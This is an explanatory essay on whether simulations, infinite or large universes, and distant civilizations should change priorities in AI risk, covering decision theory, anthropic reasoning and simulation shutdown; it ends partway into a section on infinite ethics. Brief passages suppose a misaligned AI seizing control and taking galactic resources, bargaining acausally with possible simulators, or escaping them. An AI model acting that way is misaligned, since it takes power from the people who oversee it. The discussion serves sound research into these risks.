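# How simulations, alien civilizations and distant worlds might change AI strategy

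## What the arguments are and what they assume

AI strategy is the problem of deciding which risks from advanced AI deserve effort, in what order, and by what means. Most writing on it deals only with Earth. A smaller group of writers, mostly philosophers and people in the effective altruism movement (who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), has asked whether facts about the universe as a whole should change those decisions. Humanity may be living in a computer simulation. Other civilizations may exist, some close enough to meet one day and others too distant ever to contact. Space may be infinite. For each possibility, someone has argued that certain AI risks matter more, or less, than they seem to when we consider only Earth.

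### The reasoning these arguments would alter

The usual case for putting AI risk first starts from how much there is to lose. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support. He assumed 10¹³ stars with ten billion biological humans around each. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

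Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. A ten-year delay out of a billion years loses a hundred-millionth of the total, while never settling loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of failure by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His argument was addressed to utilitarians who count all future lives. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive has to weigh speed too, since those people may die while waiting.

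A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ greatly from what its makers intended, could cause this failure by killing everyone, or by taking control and using the resources of other galaxies for ends that people would find worthless. The standard conclusion is therefore that reducing these two risks comes first.

The stakes are enormous but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today can never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls everything within that limit the "affectable" universe, also known as the reachable universe. It contains less than 5% of the currently observable galaxies. The figure assumes that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density, and physicists are divided on that. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026)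 reports an open online poll of 1,675 respondents, in which 24.0% favoured a constant dark energy and 25.9% favoured one that varies over time.

In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), a doctoral thesis on several of the cosmic arguments, Joseph Carlsmith identifies two underlying premises. The empirical premise is that people alive now can improve, in expectation, a very large but finite number of future lives. The moral premise is that, because of that number, the far future should be the focus of attention. Either premise can fail. Bostrom himself left two gaps open in his footnotes, where he noted that another civilization might settle a distant region before humanity got there and set aside the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people.

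An argument that successfully exploited one of those gaps would be what Bostrom calls a crucial consideration in his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. Such a consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing some broad goal, rather than calling for a small adjustment. The move from speed to safety is an example. Someone persuaded by the count of lost lives might have spent a career accelerating technology, but the comparison between decades and billions of years is a reason not to. Further considerations can reverse the verdict again. Bostrom calls a series of such reversals a deliberation ladder, and he sees no clear reason to think that the rung where someone stops is the last.

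### The cosmic arguments in brief

- A civilization with enough computing power could run ancestor simulations, recreations of its own past detailed enough to contain conscious people. If simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, people with experiences like ours are probably simulated. The far future might then matter less to present choices, because a simulation could stop long before anyone in it reached another galaxy.
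- An infinite universe may already contain infinite amounts of good and bad. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged, so a moral view that compares totals might give no reason to prefer a safe AI to a disastrous one.
- Some distant agents may make decisions much as people here do, which would make a choice on Earth evidence about theirs. Helping their values is then evidence that they help ours. This is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it might favour building AI that cooperates with other value systems.
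- An AI that had seized control could not be certain that it was outside a simulation. If it suspected that simulators might reward it for leaving humans alone, it might do so at little cost to itself. A bargain of this kind is a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction or simulation of the other.
- Powerful beings elsewhere may already share norms. Bostrom's term for whatever beings have preferences that prevail at the largest scale is the cosmic host, and he has argued that AI built on Earth should perhaps respect what they want.
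- Expanding civilizations, which settle other stars and galaxies and keep what they take, may be common. Aliens would then use much of what an extinct humanity left behind, whereas a misaligned AI that spread through space would take resources from them as well as from us.
- An AI-run civilization may one day meet another. If so, its habits in bargaining and the relative costs of attack and defence across intergalactic distances could decide how much of the future goes to waste in conflict, which might be a reason to shape those habits early.

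### Reasons to expect a large world

Several of these arguments require a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse so big that it probably contains many civilizations we could never contact, including some very like ours. Only part of the case for a large world is close to settled.

Light has had time to reach Earth only from matter that now lies within 46.4 billion light years. This horizon is centred on Earth because the observers are there, and Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies beyond it to continue much the same. How far it continues is less certain, because space might curve back on itself like the surface of a sphere or connect up like a doughnut, and either shape would make its volume finite.

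Measurements of curvature test the first possibility. The curvature parameter is zero for flat space, negative for a closed, spherical universe and positive for an open one, which in its simplest form is infinite. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's map of the universe with data on the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light there is, and finds a value of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard errors on the open side. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) recounts that earlier microwave data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, leaned towards a closed universe. Space is therefore flat as far as anyone can tell. This rules out a small sphere but not a huge one, since a small patch of a huge sphere also looks flat. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites a 2011 analysis that found, with 99% confidence,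 that the whole universe is at least about 7.7 times the size of the observable part.

The argument that exact copies of us exist assumes that space is infinite, or nearly so, with matter spread fairly evenly throughout. A region of a given size has finitely many possible histories, so an endless supply of regions would repeat them. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, conclude that there are infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours. Max Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, makes a crude estimate that the nearest exact copy of a given person is about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away, while the radius of the observable universe is about 4 × 10²⁶ metres. He thinks the copy is likely to be much closer, because planet formation and evolution make people less improbable than random arrangements of matter, but the distance would still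 be enormous. Even eight observable universes would probably not be enough to contain a near-copy of Earth. Cooperation at a distance requires only agents who make decisions as we do, even if they resemble us in no other way.

The main physical reason to believe in so much space is inflation, a proposed burst of exponential expansion in the very early universe. It would explain why space is so flat and why regions too far apart to have ever exchanged light look so alike. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, Alan Guth argues that once inflation starts, it typically never ends everywhere. It stops in some places, each of which becomes a "pocket universe", and continues between them, producing pockets without limit. Nobody can observe the pockets beyond our own. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) describes inflation as the dominant account of the early universe, but lists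 finely tuned starting conditions among its problems. Another problem is that when everything happens infinitely often, physicists have no agreed way to say which outcomes are common. Inflation also has less support than textbooks suggest. In the poll by Afshordi and colleagues, 50.8% chose it as the best explanation of the early-universe puzzles, as did 34 of 77 respondents in the smaller *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), held at a conference.

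Dark energy also provides an indirect argument for a multiverse whose physical constants differ from place to place. Its density is roughly 10¹²⁰ times smaller than theory would naturally suggest. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large the density could be without preventing galaxies from forming, and astronomers later measured a value not far below his limit. If the density varies among pocket universes, observers will find themselves only where it is small. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, finds this argument persuasive but says the multiverse remains a hypothesis that no experiment has confirmed. About a fifth of respondents to the *Big Mysteries* poll accepted this type of explanation for the constants of nature.

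The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also imply a large world, even if space is finite. It holds that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, so other branches contain near-copies of us. But as Janssen points out, the standard interpretations predict identical results for every experiment, so no experiment can show which one is correct. In the same poll, 11.0% chose many-worlds and 35.7% chose the more traditional Copenhagen interpretation.

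### Choices as causes and choices as evidence

Even if distant near-copies exist, no signal from Earth will ever reach them. Whether they should affect anyone's decisions therefore depends on a philosophical dispute about what makes a choice rational.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. The two views nearly always lead to the same choice. The standard case where they differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A highly reliable predictor sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and the player then chooses whether to take the closed box alone or both boxes. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player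 to take both.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist treats each choice as evidence of what the predictor predicted. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box would get $990,000 on average, and people who take both would get $11,000. By this calculation, taking one box is better as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

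Defenders of CDT hold that a decision should aim at good outcomes, not at signs of them. David Lewis complained that EDT amounts to managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right but chose the wrong example, because other theories without that fault also favour taking one box. They offer a new example. One objection to CDT is that people who take one box tend to leave rich. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises one alternative to CDT, accepts this for a version with transparent boxes but replies that being rewarded for a choice does not make it rational. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives examples that count against both CDT and EDT and proposes a theory to replace them.

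The case that matters most for distant civilizations is a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy. Let two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and let a lone defector receive 4 while the other gets 0. Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other player does, so a causal decision theorist defects, even against a psychological twin. For an evidential decision theorist the answer turns on the probability *c* that the twin makes the same choice:

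- cooperating has an expected value of 3*c*;
- defecting has an expected value of *c* + 4(1 − *c*), which is 4 − 3*c*.

Cooperating is the better choice when *c* is above two thirds. This means that cooperating must raise the probability that the twin cooperates by more than a third, compared with defecting. That difference is the correlation between their decisions. It is close to 1 for an exact copy, but nobody knows what it is for a distant alien philosopher, and much of the argument over ECL is about this correlation.

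Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* introduced a third approach, now known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy (a complete plan for responding to any observation) that looked best given its beliefs before it observed anything. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, paying on tails looks like the best policy because it is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin lands tails, followers of both CDT and EDT refuse to pay, as the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, but an updateless agent pays. Such an agent may therefore keep bargains that it would have wanted to make before learning which civilization it belonged to.

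### Reasoning from one's own existence

The simulation argument and estimates of alien numbers raise the different problem of what people should infer from existing and from finding themselves where they do. Two competing rules address this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like them exist.

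In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss in an otherwise empty world creates one observer on heads and nine on tails, each in an identical sealed room. Each observer wakes up knowing the set-up. Under SSA, the probability of tails stays at 50%, because someone would wake up either way. Under SIA, tails gets nine times the weight of heads because nine times as many observers wake up, so its probability is 90%.

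Suppose the observer then learns that she is in room one, which is occupied whichever way the coin lands. Under SSA, she was certain to be in that room on heads and had a one in nine chance of being there on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 90%. Under SIA, the same information cancels the earlier shift and returns the probability to 50%. Humanity seems to be in a comparable position, early in what could be a very long history. Under SSA, being early is evidence that the history will be short, but SIA can cancel this inference.

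Carlsmith argues for SIA, which has an odd consequence of its own. If two theories fit the data equally well but one implies a trillion times as many observers, a follower of SIA would be almost certain of that theory and would see little point in testing it by experiment. Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. Carlsmith suggests that we should consider accepting the result. Anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to believe in a large world before looking at any astronomical evidence.

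Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* replaces the question of which probability is right with the question of what to do. Copies in the same situation will choose alike, so each should ask which choice would be best if all of them made it. Suppose that in the coin example, before anyone learns a room number, every observer is offered a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Tails produces nine winning tickets and heads produces one losing ticket, so observers who care about their total winnings should buy at any price below 90 cents. If they care about average winnings, the limit is 50 cents. The first group bets as SIA would suggest and the second as SSA would, though they agree about the coin and differ only in what they value. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* applies the idea to simulations. On this approach, someone choosing for all their indistinguishable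 copies should ask how many copies there are and what fraction of them are simulated.

### The kinds of evidence available

The cases for simulation, infinite value and distant cooperation rest mostly on philosophical argument. Physics can provide firmer estimates of how far ships can travel and how many resources a war between galaxies would consume. Statistical models combine assumptions about how civilizations arise with the date humanity appeared to estimate how many others there are. Game theorists can work out how rational civilizations would bargain, given assumptions about the payoffs. The most recent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave decision problems to language models, though these existing AI systems are not the ones that would settle galaxies.

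Nobody has observed an alien civilization, a simulator, or a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). Some measurements, such as those of spatial curvature, give evidence about whether the world is large, but no observation so far tests how a distant civilization would choose or what a simulator would want.

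## The simulation argument and its consequences for priorities

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. He starts from ordinary beliefs about the world and where technology is heading, and tries to show that some combinations of those beliefs are inconsistent. Traditional sceptics instead ask how anyone could know that they are not dreaming or being deceived by a demon.

### The formula and the three options

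The argument assumes that a computer running the right processes would be conscious, whatever it is made of. It also assumes that a technologically mature civilization, which Bostrom calls "posthuman", would have enough computing power to run a vast number of ancestor simulations. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could reproduce every thought humanity has ever had by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

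That estimate covers brains and leaves out most of the physical universe. But the simulators need only make the world look right to the people inside it, so their software could leave out the details of distant stars until someone observed them through a telescope. Bostrom (2025) makes this point in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* in reply to the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who argued in 2025 that simulating our universe is nearly impossible. Bostrom thinks such critiques miss the point because they assume a fully detailed simulation. Even if full detail were possible, simulators could run a far larger number of simplified worlds with the same resources, so we would expect to be in a simplified one.

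Let *p* be the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to run ancestor simulations, and let *N* be the average number of simulated histories that each of those civilizations runs. For every unsimulated history there are then *pN* simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of people like us is

*pN* / (*pN* + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in 100 runs simulations and that each of these runs 1,000. Then *pN* is 10, and the simulated share is 10/11, or 91%. If each runs a million, the share is 99.99%. To keep it below half when *N* is a million, fewer than one civilization in a million can run simulations at all. (Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki amended the argument in 2011, because civilizations that run simulations might have had unusually small populations beforehand.)

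So either *p* is extremely small or nearly everyone like us is in a simulation. Since *p* could be small for two different reasons, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

- **Extinction:** humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman.
- **Disinterest:** any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run many simulations of its own evolutionary history, or of variations on it.
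- **Simulation:** we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom does not conclude that we are in a simulation, and more than one of the three propositions could be true. *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) restates them as claims about almost all civilizations and almost all people with experiences like ours. Inferring from these claims what an individual should believe about their own case is a separate step, and most of the philosophical criticism is about that step.

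### From a share of people to a probability

Bostrom makes that step with a principle of indifference, under which people who cannot tell which of several observers they are should divide their confidence evenly among them. If 91% of people like us are in simulations, each of us should then be 91% confident of being in one. In 2019 the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him on whether we might be early, living before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom replied that if everybody with our kind of experience guessed that they were early, almost everybody would be wrong.

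Carlsmith thinks the usual form of this reasoning fails. Suppose a man called Joe draws a map of everything he believes exists, including himself, the particular books on his shelf, and an enormous number of ancestor simulations in the far future. Nobody will remember his books by then, so no simulated person sees those exact books. Joe can therefore find himself on the map, outside the simulations. This feels like a cheat, and Carlsmith agrees that it does not work in the end. But if the future government permits only simulations of squid people with tentacles, Joe's arms look like an excellent reason to think he is not one of them. The two cases have the same structure, and a rule about "people like us" does not specify which differences to ignore.

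His reformulation asks what Joe should have believed before he observed anything. In a world with one unsimulated Earth and nine simulated ones, Joe's bookshelf is as likely to be on the unsimulated Earth as on any particular simulated one. This world therefore has ten equally probable versions, one for each Earth the bookshelf could be on, and seeing the books does not help Joe tell them apart. If he gives 5% to the version where he is unsimulated, he must give 5% to each of the nine where he is simulated, for a total of 45%. With a million simulated Earths, almost nothing is left for the unsimulated version. The squid case gives much the same result, because Joe has to take seriously a world where some other species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid.

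The problem is that large numbers can now overwhelm nearly any evidence. Suppose science had shown that simulations would take an impractical amount of computing power, and that an asteroid was about to kill everyone who might build one. Joe could still imagine a civilization that simulates a trillion planets on which science appears to show the same things. Unless he initially thought this at least a trillion times less likely, he would have to conclude that he was on one of those planets. The evidence about computing power that the argument started from would no longer matter. Joe can block this by refusing to compare worlds that contain different numbers of observers, but Carlsmith remains wary.

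Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's. He drops the premise that simulated people actually outnumber unsimulated people, which is hard to support with evidence because anyone inside a simulation has seen nothing of the world outside. He claims instead that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about technology is reliable and suggests at least a small chance that our descendants will run an enormous number of simulations of this century. In that case, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high, even if the most likely number of simulations is zero. Thomas proves that, given a principle of indifference like Bostrom's, the odds that we are in a simulation are at least as high as that expected ratio.

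In his example, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody like us is ever simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 10. We are nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them. In a world with them, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not. The three possibilities therefore have weights of 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that we are simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

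Carlsmith, responding to an earlier version of the paper, objects to holding the 10% fixed. Someone who learns that a world full of simulations leaves almost no room for unsimulated people can respond by lowering the chance that *we*, if unsimulated, will go on to create them. The difference is large:

| Possibility | 10% is the chance of simulations *if we are unsimulated* | 10% is the *overall* chance of simulations |
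|---|---|---|
| No simulations, and we are unsimulated | 8.2% | 90% |
| Many simulations, and we are unsimulated | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Many simulations, and we are in one | 90.9% | 9.9% |

Both columns follow the rule that simulated people in a world with simulations should outweigh unsimulated ones by 100 to 1. Thomas's proof is sound, but it does not show which of the two probabilities a person's evidence about the future supports. The second column also has a drawback, because anyone who adopts it must believe, because of a philosophical argument and without any new facts about our descendants, that if we are unsimulated, the chance of our descendants running simulations is only about one in 900.

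Thomas himself identifies a different weak point. The universe seems to be billions of years old and mostly lifeless, whereas most simulated universes would only look that way. If we know that ours is vast and empty, we have strong evidence that it is not a simulation, but its appearance alone is no evidence. He tentatively suggests that the argument itself could prevent us from knowing that the universe is as it appears, but he admits he has no compelling case for this.

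In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Harris doesn't challenge the inference but defends the disinterest option. Each simulation runs on computers in the level above it, so all nested simulations ultimately draw on the finite resources of unsimulated reality. A civilization that starts a simulation should expect its simulated people to start their own, and so on until the demand exceeds those resources. Civilizations higher up might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulation that tries to build another. A civilization that cannot rule out being simulated therefore has a selfish reason never to start a simulation.

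Harris considers the objection that civilizations are often reckless, as humanity has been over nuclear weapons and the climate. He replies that those dangers persist largely because each country gains by acting alone, whereas every party has its own reason to avoid being switched off. Cheaper computing would not reassure them either, because a simulated civilization can measure only simulated resources. But even if 9,999 civilizations in 10,000 refrain, there would still be 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one if the remaining civilization runs a million histories. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, adds that simulations would eventually become cheap enough for small groups to run. Restraint would then also require central control, or almost everyone's compliance, within each civilization.

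### Published probabilities

In 2003 Bostrom recommended spreading confidence across the three options. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, interprets this as a probability of about one third that we are in a simulation. Harris cites estimates of about 20% from Bostrom in 2005 and roughly 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers in 2022. Another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, thinks the hypothesis is highly improbable but deserves some weight in practice. By 2025 Bostrom would say only that he gives it a "substantial probability", partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has.

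These figures differ because people assign different probabilities to the ways in which simulated people might fail to outnumber us. None of the figures is based on measurement. Bostrom tries to rule out every possibility except extinction and a lack of interest in running simulations, while Chalmers leaves more open, including the possibility that simulated people would not be conscious. Bostrom reports that many people accept the argument and think it is obvious which option is true, but they pick different ones. He suspects that most of them are overconfident. *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025) provides an online calculator for readers to work out their own answer.

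Saad, unusually, puts numbers on some of the inputs. If technological progress continues through the next century, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious inhabitants will become feasible. If they do, he puts the chance that nobody runs thousands of them at 25%, which includes about 15% for a future in which people lose control to AI systems that choose not to. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance that people or their successors will run them on a large scale. This is a forecast about our future and covers many kinds of simulation besides ancestor simulations, so it does not translate directly into a probability that we are in one.

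The simulation argument depends on how many minds believe they live in something like the present century, and a tiny fraction of a galactic civilization's computing power could run a great many such minds. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are we so good to simulate* doubts that a civilization would devote far more computing power to deceived minds than to minds in touch with the real world, since each takes about as much to run. The commenter may be right, but minds that know they live in the distant future are not in our position, so they do not count in the comparison.

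### Near-term help and the far future

The model in Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* is the clearest account of what would change for altruists if the probability that we live in a simulation is high enough to take seriously. By "future fanaticism" he means the view that near-term help is negligible compared with effects on the far future.

The model compares an action that helps beings alive in the coming decades with one that aims at the far future. Most simulations of our period would probably be short, because a computer can run many short ones with the computing power that one long one needs. Near-term help works in a short simulation just as it does on an unsimulated Earth, but efforts to shape the next billion years achieve nothing in a simulation that ends long before then. Since all copies of a decision-maker choose alike, a choice to help in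 the near term has an effect in every copy's world, while a choice to influence the far future has one only in the unsimulated worlds.

The rest is bookkeeping. Let *E* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and *M* the amount that an average civilization on the verge of settling space will later create. Three further quantities matter:

- *D* is how much harder it is to help a given amount of experience in the far future than now.
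- *T* is how much more each unit of future experience matters, because digital minds might have more intense feelings or be easier to influence for the better.
- *F* is the fraction of all future experience that takes place in simulations of planets at our stage.

On an unsimulated Earth, the far-future action is worth *M* × *T* × *D*. There are *F* × *M* / *E* simulated Earths for each unsimulated one. The near-term action is worth *E* on every Earth, so across all the copies it is worth *E* + *F* × *M*. Dividing the first total by the second gives

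far-future value / near-term value = *T* × *D* / (*E*/*M* + *F*).

Because *E*/*M* is very small, the answer is close to *T* × *D* / *F* unless *F* is also very small. This approximation does not depend on the size of the future, because a bigger future offers more to influence but also has the resources to run more simulated Earths.

Take a future with 10¹² times as much experience as the near term, and suppose that it is 1,000 times harder to influence and no more intense (*D* = 0.001 and *T* = 1):

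| Fraction of future experience in simulations like ours | Simulated Earths per unsimulated one | Value of near-term action | Value of far-future action | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 billion | Far future, by a billion |
| One millionth | 1 million | About 1 million | 1 billion | Far future, by 1,000 |
| One hundredth | 10 billion | About 10 billion | 1 billion | Near term, by 10 |

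If the future were 1,000 times larger again, the far future's lead in the middle row would still be 1,000.

Tomasik uses different numbers. He sets *D* at 10⁻³, combining a factor of 10 for the difficulty of knowing whether an action will do good in the long run with a factor of 100 for later generations, or their AI systems, overriding what we do. He sets *T* at 10⁴, since even a tiny proportion of extraordinarily intense experiences would raise the average. He sets *F* at one in a million, assuming that a ten-thousandth of future experience goes into ancestor simulations and that 1% of those cover a period like ours. These values favor the far future by a factor of 10 million. With no simulations and an *M* of 10³⁰ times *E*, the factor would have been 10³¹.

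He concludes that helping the far future will probably still come out ahead after better analysis, but by much less than a fanatic would have supposed. He calls his inputs guesses. *F* might be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵, and he uses single values where a full calculation would average over his uncertainty. Uncertainty about *F* alone could not reverse his result, because his values of *T* and *D* multiply to 10 and *F* cannot exceed 1, so the far future comes out ahead by a factor of at least ten. Near-term help comes out ahead only if future experience is less intense than he assumes, or harder to influence.

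The model works even if the simulation hypothesis is unlikely. If there were only a 1% chance that simulations like ours are reasonably common, Tomasik's ratio would rise about a hundredfold, to a billion, which is still far below 10³¹. But the model depends heavily on choosing for all one's copies at once. Someone who thinks of herself as a single person with a 75% chance of being unsimulated keeps three quarters of the astronomical stakes and has no copies whose good deeds she can count. For her, the far future takes priority almost as easily as before. Tomasik accepts that this reply works for people who see themselves as only one of their copies, but he thinks it is a mistake to see oneself that way.

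Other objections concern value. Someone who thinks that a thousand identical lives matter little more than one will see little added value in a good deed repeated across a thousand simulations. Tomasik disagrees, pointing out that every possible experience happens somewhere in an infinite universe, yet we don't conclude that preventing pain is pointless. He is more troubled by a side effect of his example of near-term help, which is reducing the number of wild animals that suffer. A simulated Earth with fewer animals would take fewer resources to run, and the simulators might use the freed resources to run more Earths.

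The model most weakens the case for work whose benefits lie entirely in the far future, such as trying to influence the values of a civilization millions of years from now. It does less to weaken the case for preventing a misaligned AI from killing everyone, because if the danger is only decades away, success also saves people alive now, in every simulation that runs long enough to include the event. Tomasik also notes that *D* may be less severe for preventing extinction, because later generations can reverse a change in values more easily than they can undo humanity's survival.

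### Shutdown as a risk

A simulated world can also end because somebody turns it off. Greene, whose work Harris builds on, argues that we might prompt a shutdown by building ancestor simulations or by running physics experiments to find out whether we are in one.

His central case concerns Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her own past life millions of times with small variations. To stop simulations from nesting endlessly, the program terminates any simulated Margaret who decides to run it. Running the program is worth +1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

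If Margaret decides to run the program, her simulated selves probably decide the same, and they outnumber the original by millions to one. Under evidential decision theory, her decision to run it is therefore overwhelming evidence that she is about to be terminated, so she should refrain. Causal decision theory gives a less clear answer, because running the program seems more likely to kill her the more she expects to run it, and safer the more she expects to refrain. Some causal decision theorists would say that neither choice is stable. Greene thinks that running the program is plainly irrational. He also concludes that if Margaret refrains for reasons the original Margaret would share, she can infer that no simulations exist and that she is the original.

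Unlike Margaret, people on Earth do not know the rules. Greene argues that the danger still applies to them, because scientists do not accept even a small chance of destroying everything to get an interesting result. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists checked whether its collisions could be catastrophic. He suggests that even if the chance of disaster had been 0.001%, only extraordinary benefits would have justified going ahead.

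But the collider's safety case used well-tested physics, whereas Greene has to infer a termination policy from the habits of today's programmers. They usually kill a program that is using up resources, since this is simpler than altering it while it runs. Altering a historical simulation could also spoil it as an experiment. He adds that research needs many runs, while entertainment may need only one, so we should not assume we are more likely to be in an entertainment simulation. These are reasons to consider termination possible, but we can't estimate its probability from them.

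The case against physics experiments has a similar form. In 2012 Silas Beane and two colleagues proposed looking for signs of a simulation in the arrival directions of very energetic cosmic rays. Greene compares this to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We would learn little from finding nothing, since a good simulation would show no signs. A clear positive result might change history so much that the simulation was no longer useful to whoever was running it. Bostrom agrees that a decisive test would probably be unwise but doubts that anyone could design one, because the simulators could fake the readings. Philosophical argument should be safe, because unsimulated civilizations would make the same arguments. Saad notes that other philosophers, including David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham, have given reasons to think that discovering the truth would not be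 dangerous.

Saad's own survey covers a much wider range of risks. Simulations could cause catastrophes by containing huge numbers of suffering minds, or help prevent them by letting researchers test policies safely. He also lists events that might end our world if it is a simulation: using too much computing power, losing the simulators' interest, winning whatever game they are playing, or containing so much suffering that they feel obliged to stop it. Creating superintelligence might also end it, because the simulators might fear that the superintelligence would escape. That would count against building it, but Saad points out that superintelligence might also reduce other catastrophic risks, or even the risk of shutdown.

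He argues that the risk of shutdown weakens the case for prioritising the far future even if we cannot affect that risk. With a constant 0.1% annual risk, a simulation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. But the effect is limited for anyone who doubts the simulation hypothesis. Someone who gives it a 25% probability expects no shutdown in the other 75% of cases, so on a single-copy view the risk removes at most a quarter of the far future's expected value.

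Shutting down the simulation could even be the lesser evil if the future seemed certain to contain far more suffering than happiness. Saad describes this as a long-shot escape hatch, but warns that using it too soon could be a catastrophic moral error.

### What anyone could know about the simulators

Almost every proposal for acting on the simulation argument relies on a guess about what the simulators want, and different guesses lead to opposite advice. Researchers studying history would want us to carry on as normal, while an audience might prefer surprises. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who might be in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about humanity's future and live more for today. Bostrom replies that such considerations are weak and that others partly cancel them. He advises doing, to a first approximation, what we would do anyway. He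 makes a partial exception for superintelligence, because the thought of simulators might affect what such a system chooses to do.

Our best evidence about the simulators' motives is our own. If we are in an ancestor simulation, its makers descend from people something like us, so we can ask why we would build one. Even then, as Greene says, people today disagree so widely about ethics that predicting the morals of a posthuman civilization is close to guesswork. He compares the hope that simulators would transfer us to paradise with speculative theology. If the simulators are not recreating their own past, we have even less evidence. Bostrom says it is unclear how anyone could estimate whether the simulators' world resembles ours.

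Evidence can still change how likely each of his three options seems. If humanity approached technological maturity without meeting serious danger, extinction would seem less likely to be the general fate of civilizations, and disinterest and simulation would both seem more likely. If advanced technology turned out to be almost impossible to survive, both would seem less likely. How dangerous AI proves to be is therefore indirect evidence about whether we are in a simulation.

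It is less clear what we should conclude if people one day ran their own ancestor simulations. Greene and Bostrom have both said that being about to do so would be strong evidence that we are simulated, because it would count against the alternatives, that civilizations go extinct before they can run such simulations or have no interest in running them. Thomas disagrees. Suppose an unsimulated civilization ran 100 simulated worlds, and each of those ran 100 more, which ran none. About 99% of all the worlds would then contain no simulations. Finding simulations in our world would show that it wasn't one of those, and would raise the chance that it was the unsimulated one from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. We would still probably be simulated, but the discovery would have made that slightly less likely.

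Anyone who accepts the simulation argument's assumptions and expects civilizations like ours to run ancestor simulations in great numbers cannot be confident of living outside one. To act on this, a planner would still need to know how long the simulations last, what share of the future they take up and what makes their owners end them. Those facts, if they exist, are about a level of reality that no one here has observed.

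## Whether actions matter in an infinite universe

If the universe is infinite and has civilizations throughout it, it contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, whatever happens on Earth. In his 2011 paper *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom argued that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by how good they make the world as a whole.

To see why, suppose that every life is worth 1, and let three people stand for all of humanity:

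| Outcome | Value of lives on Earth | Value of lives elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prevent an AI catastrophe | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | ∞ |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | ∞ |
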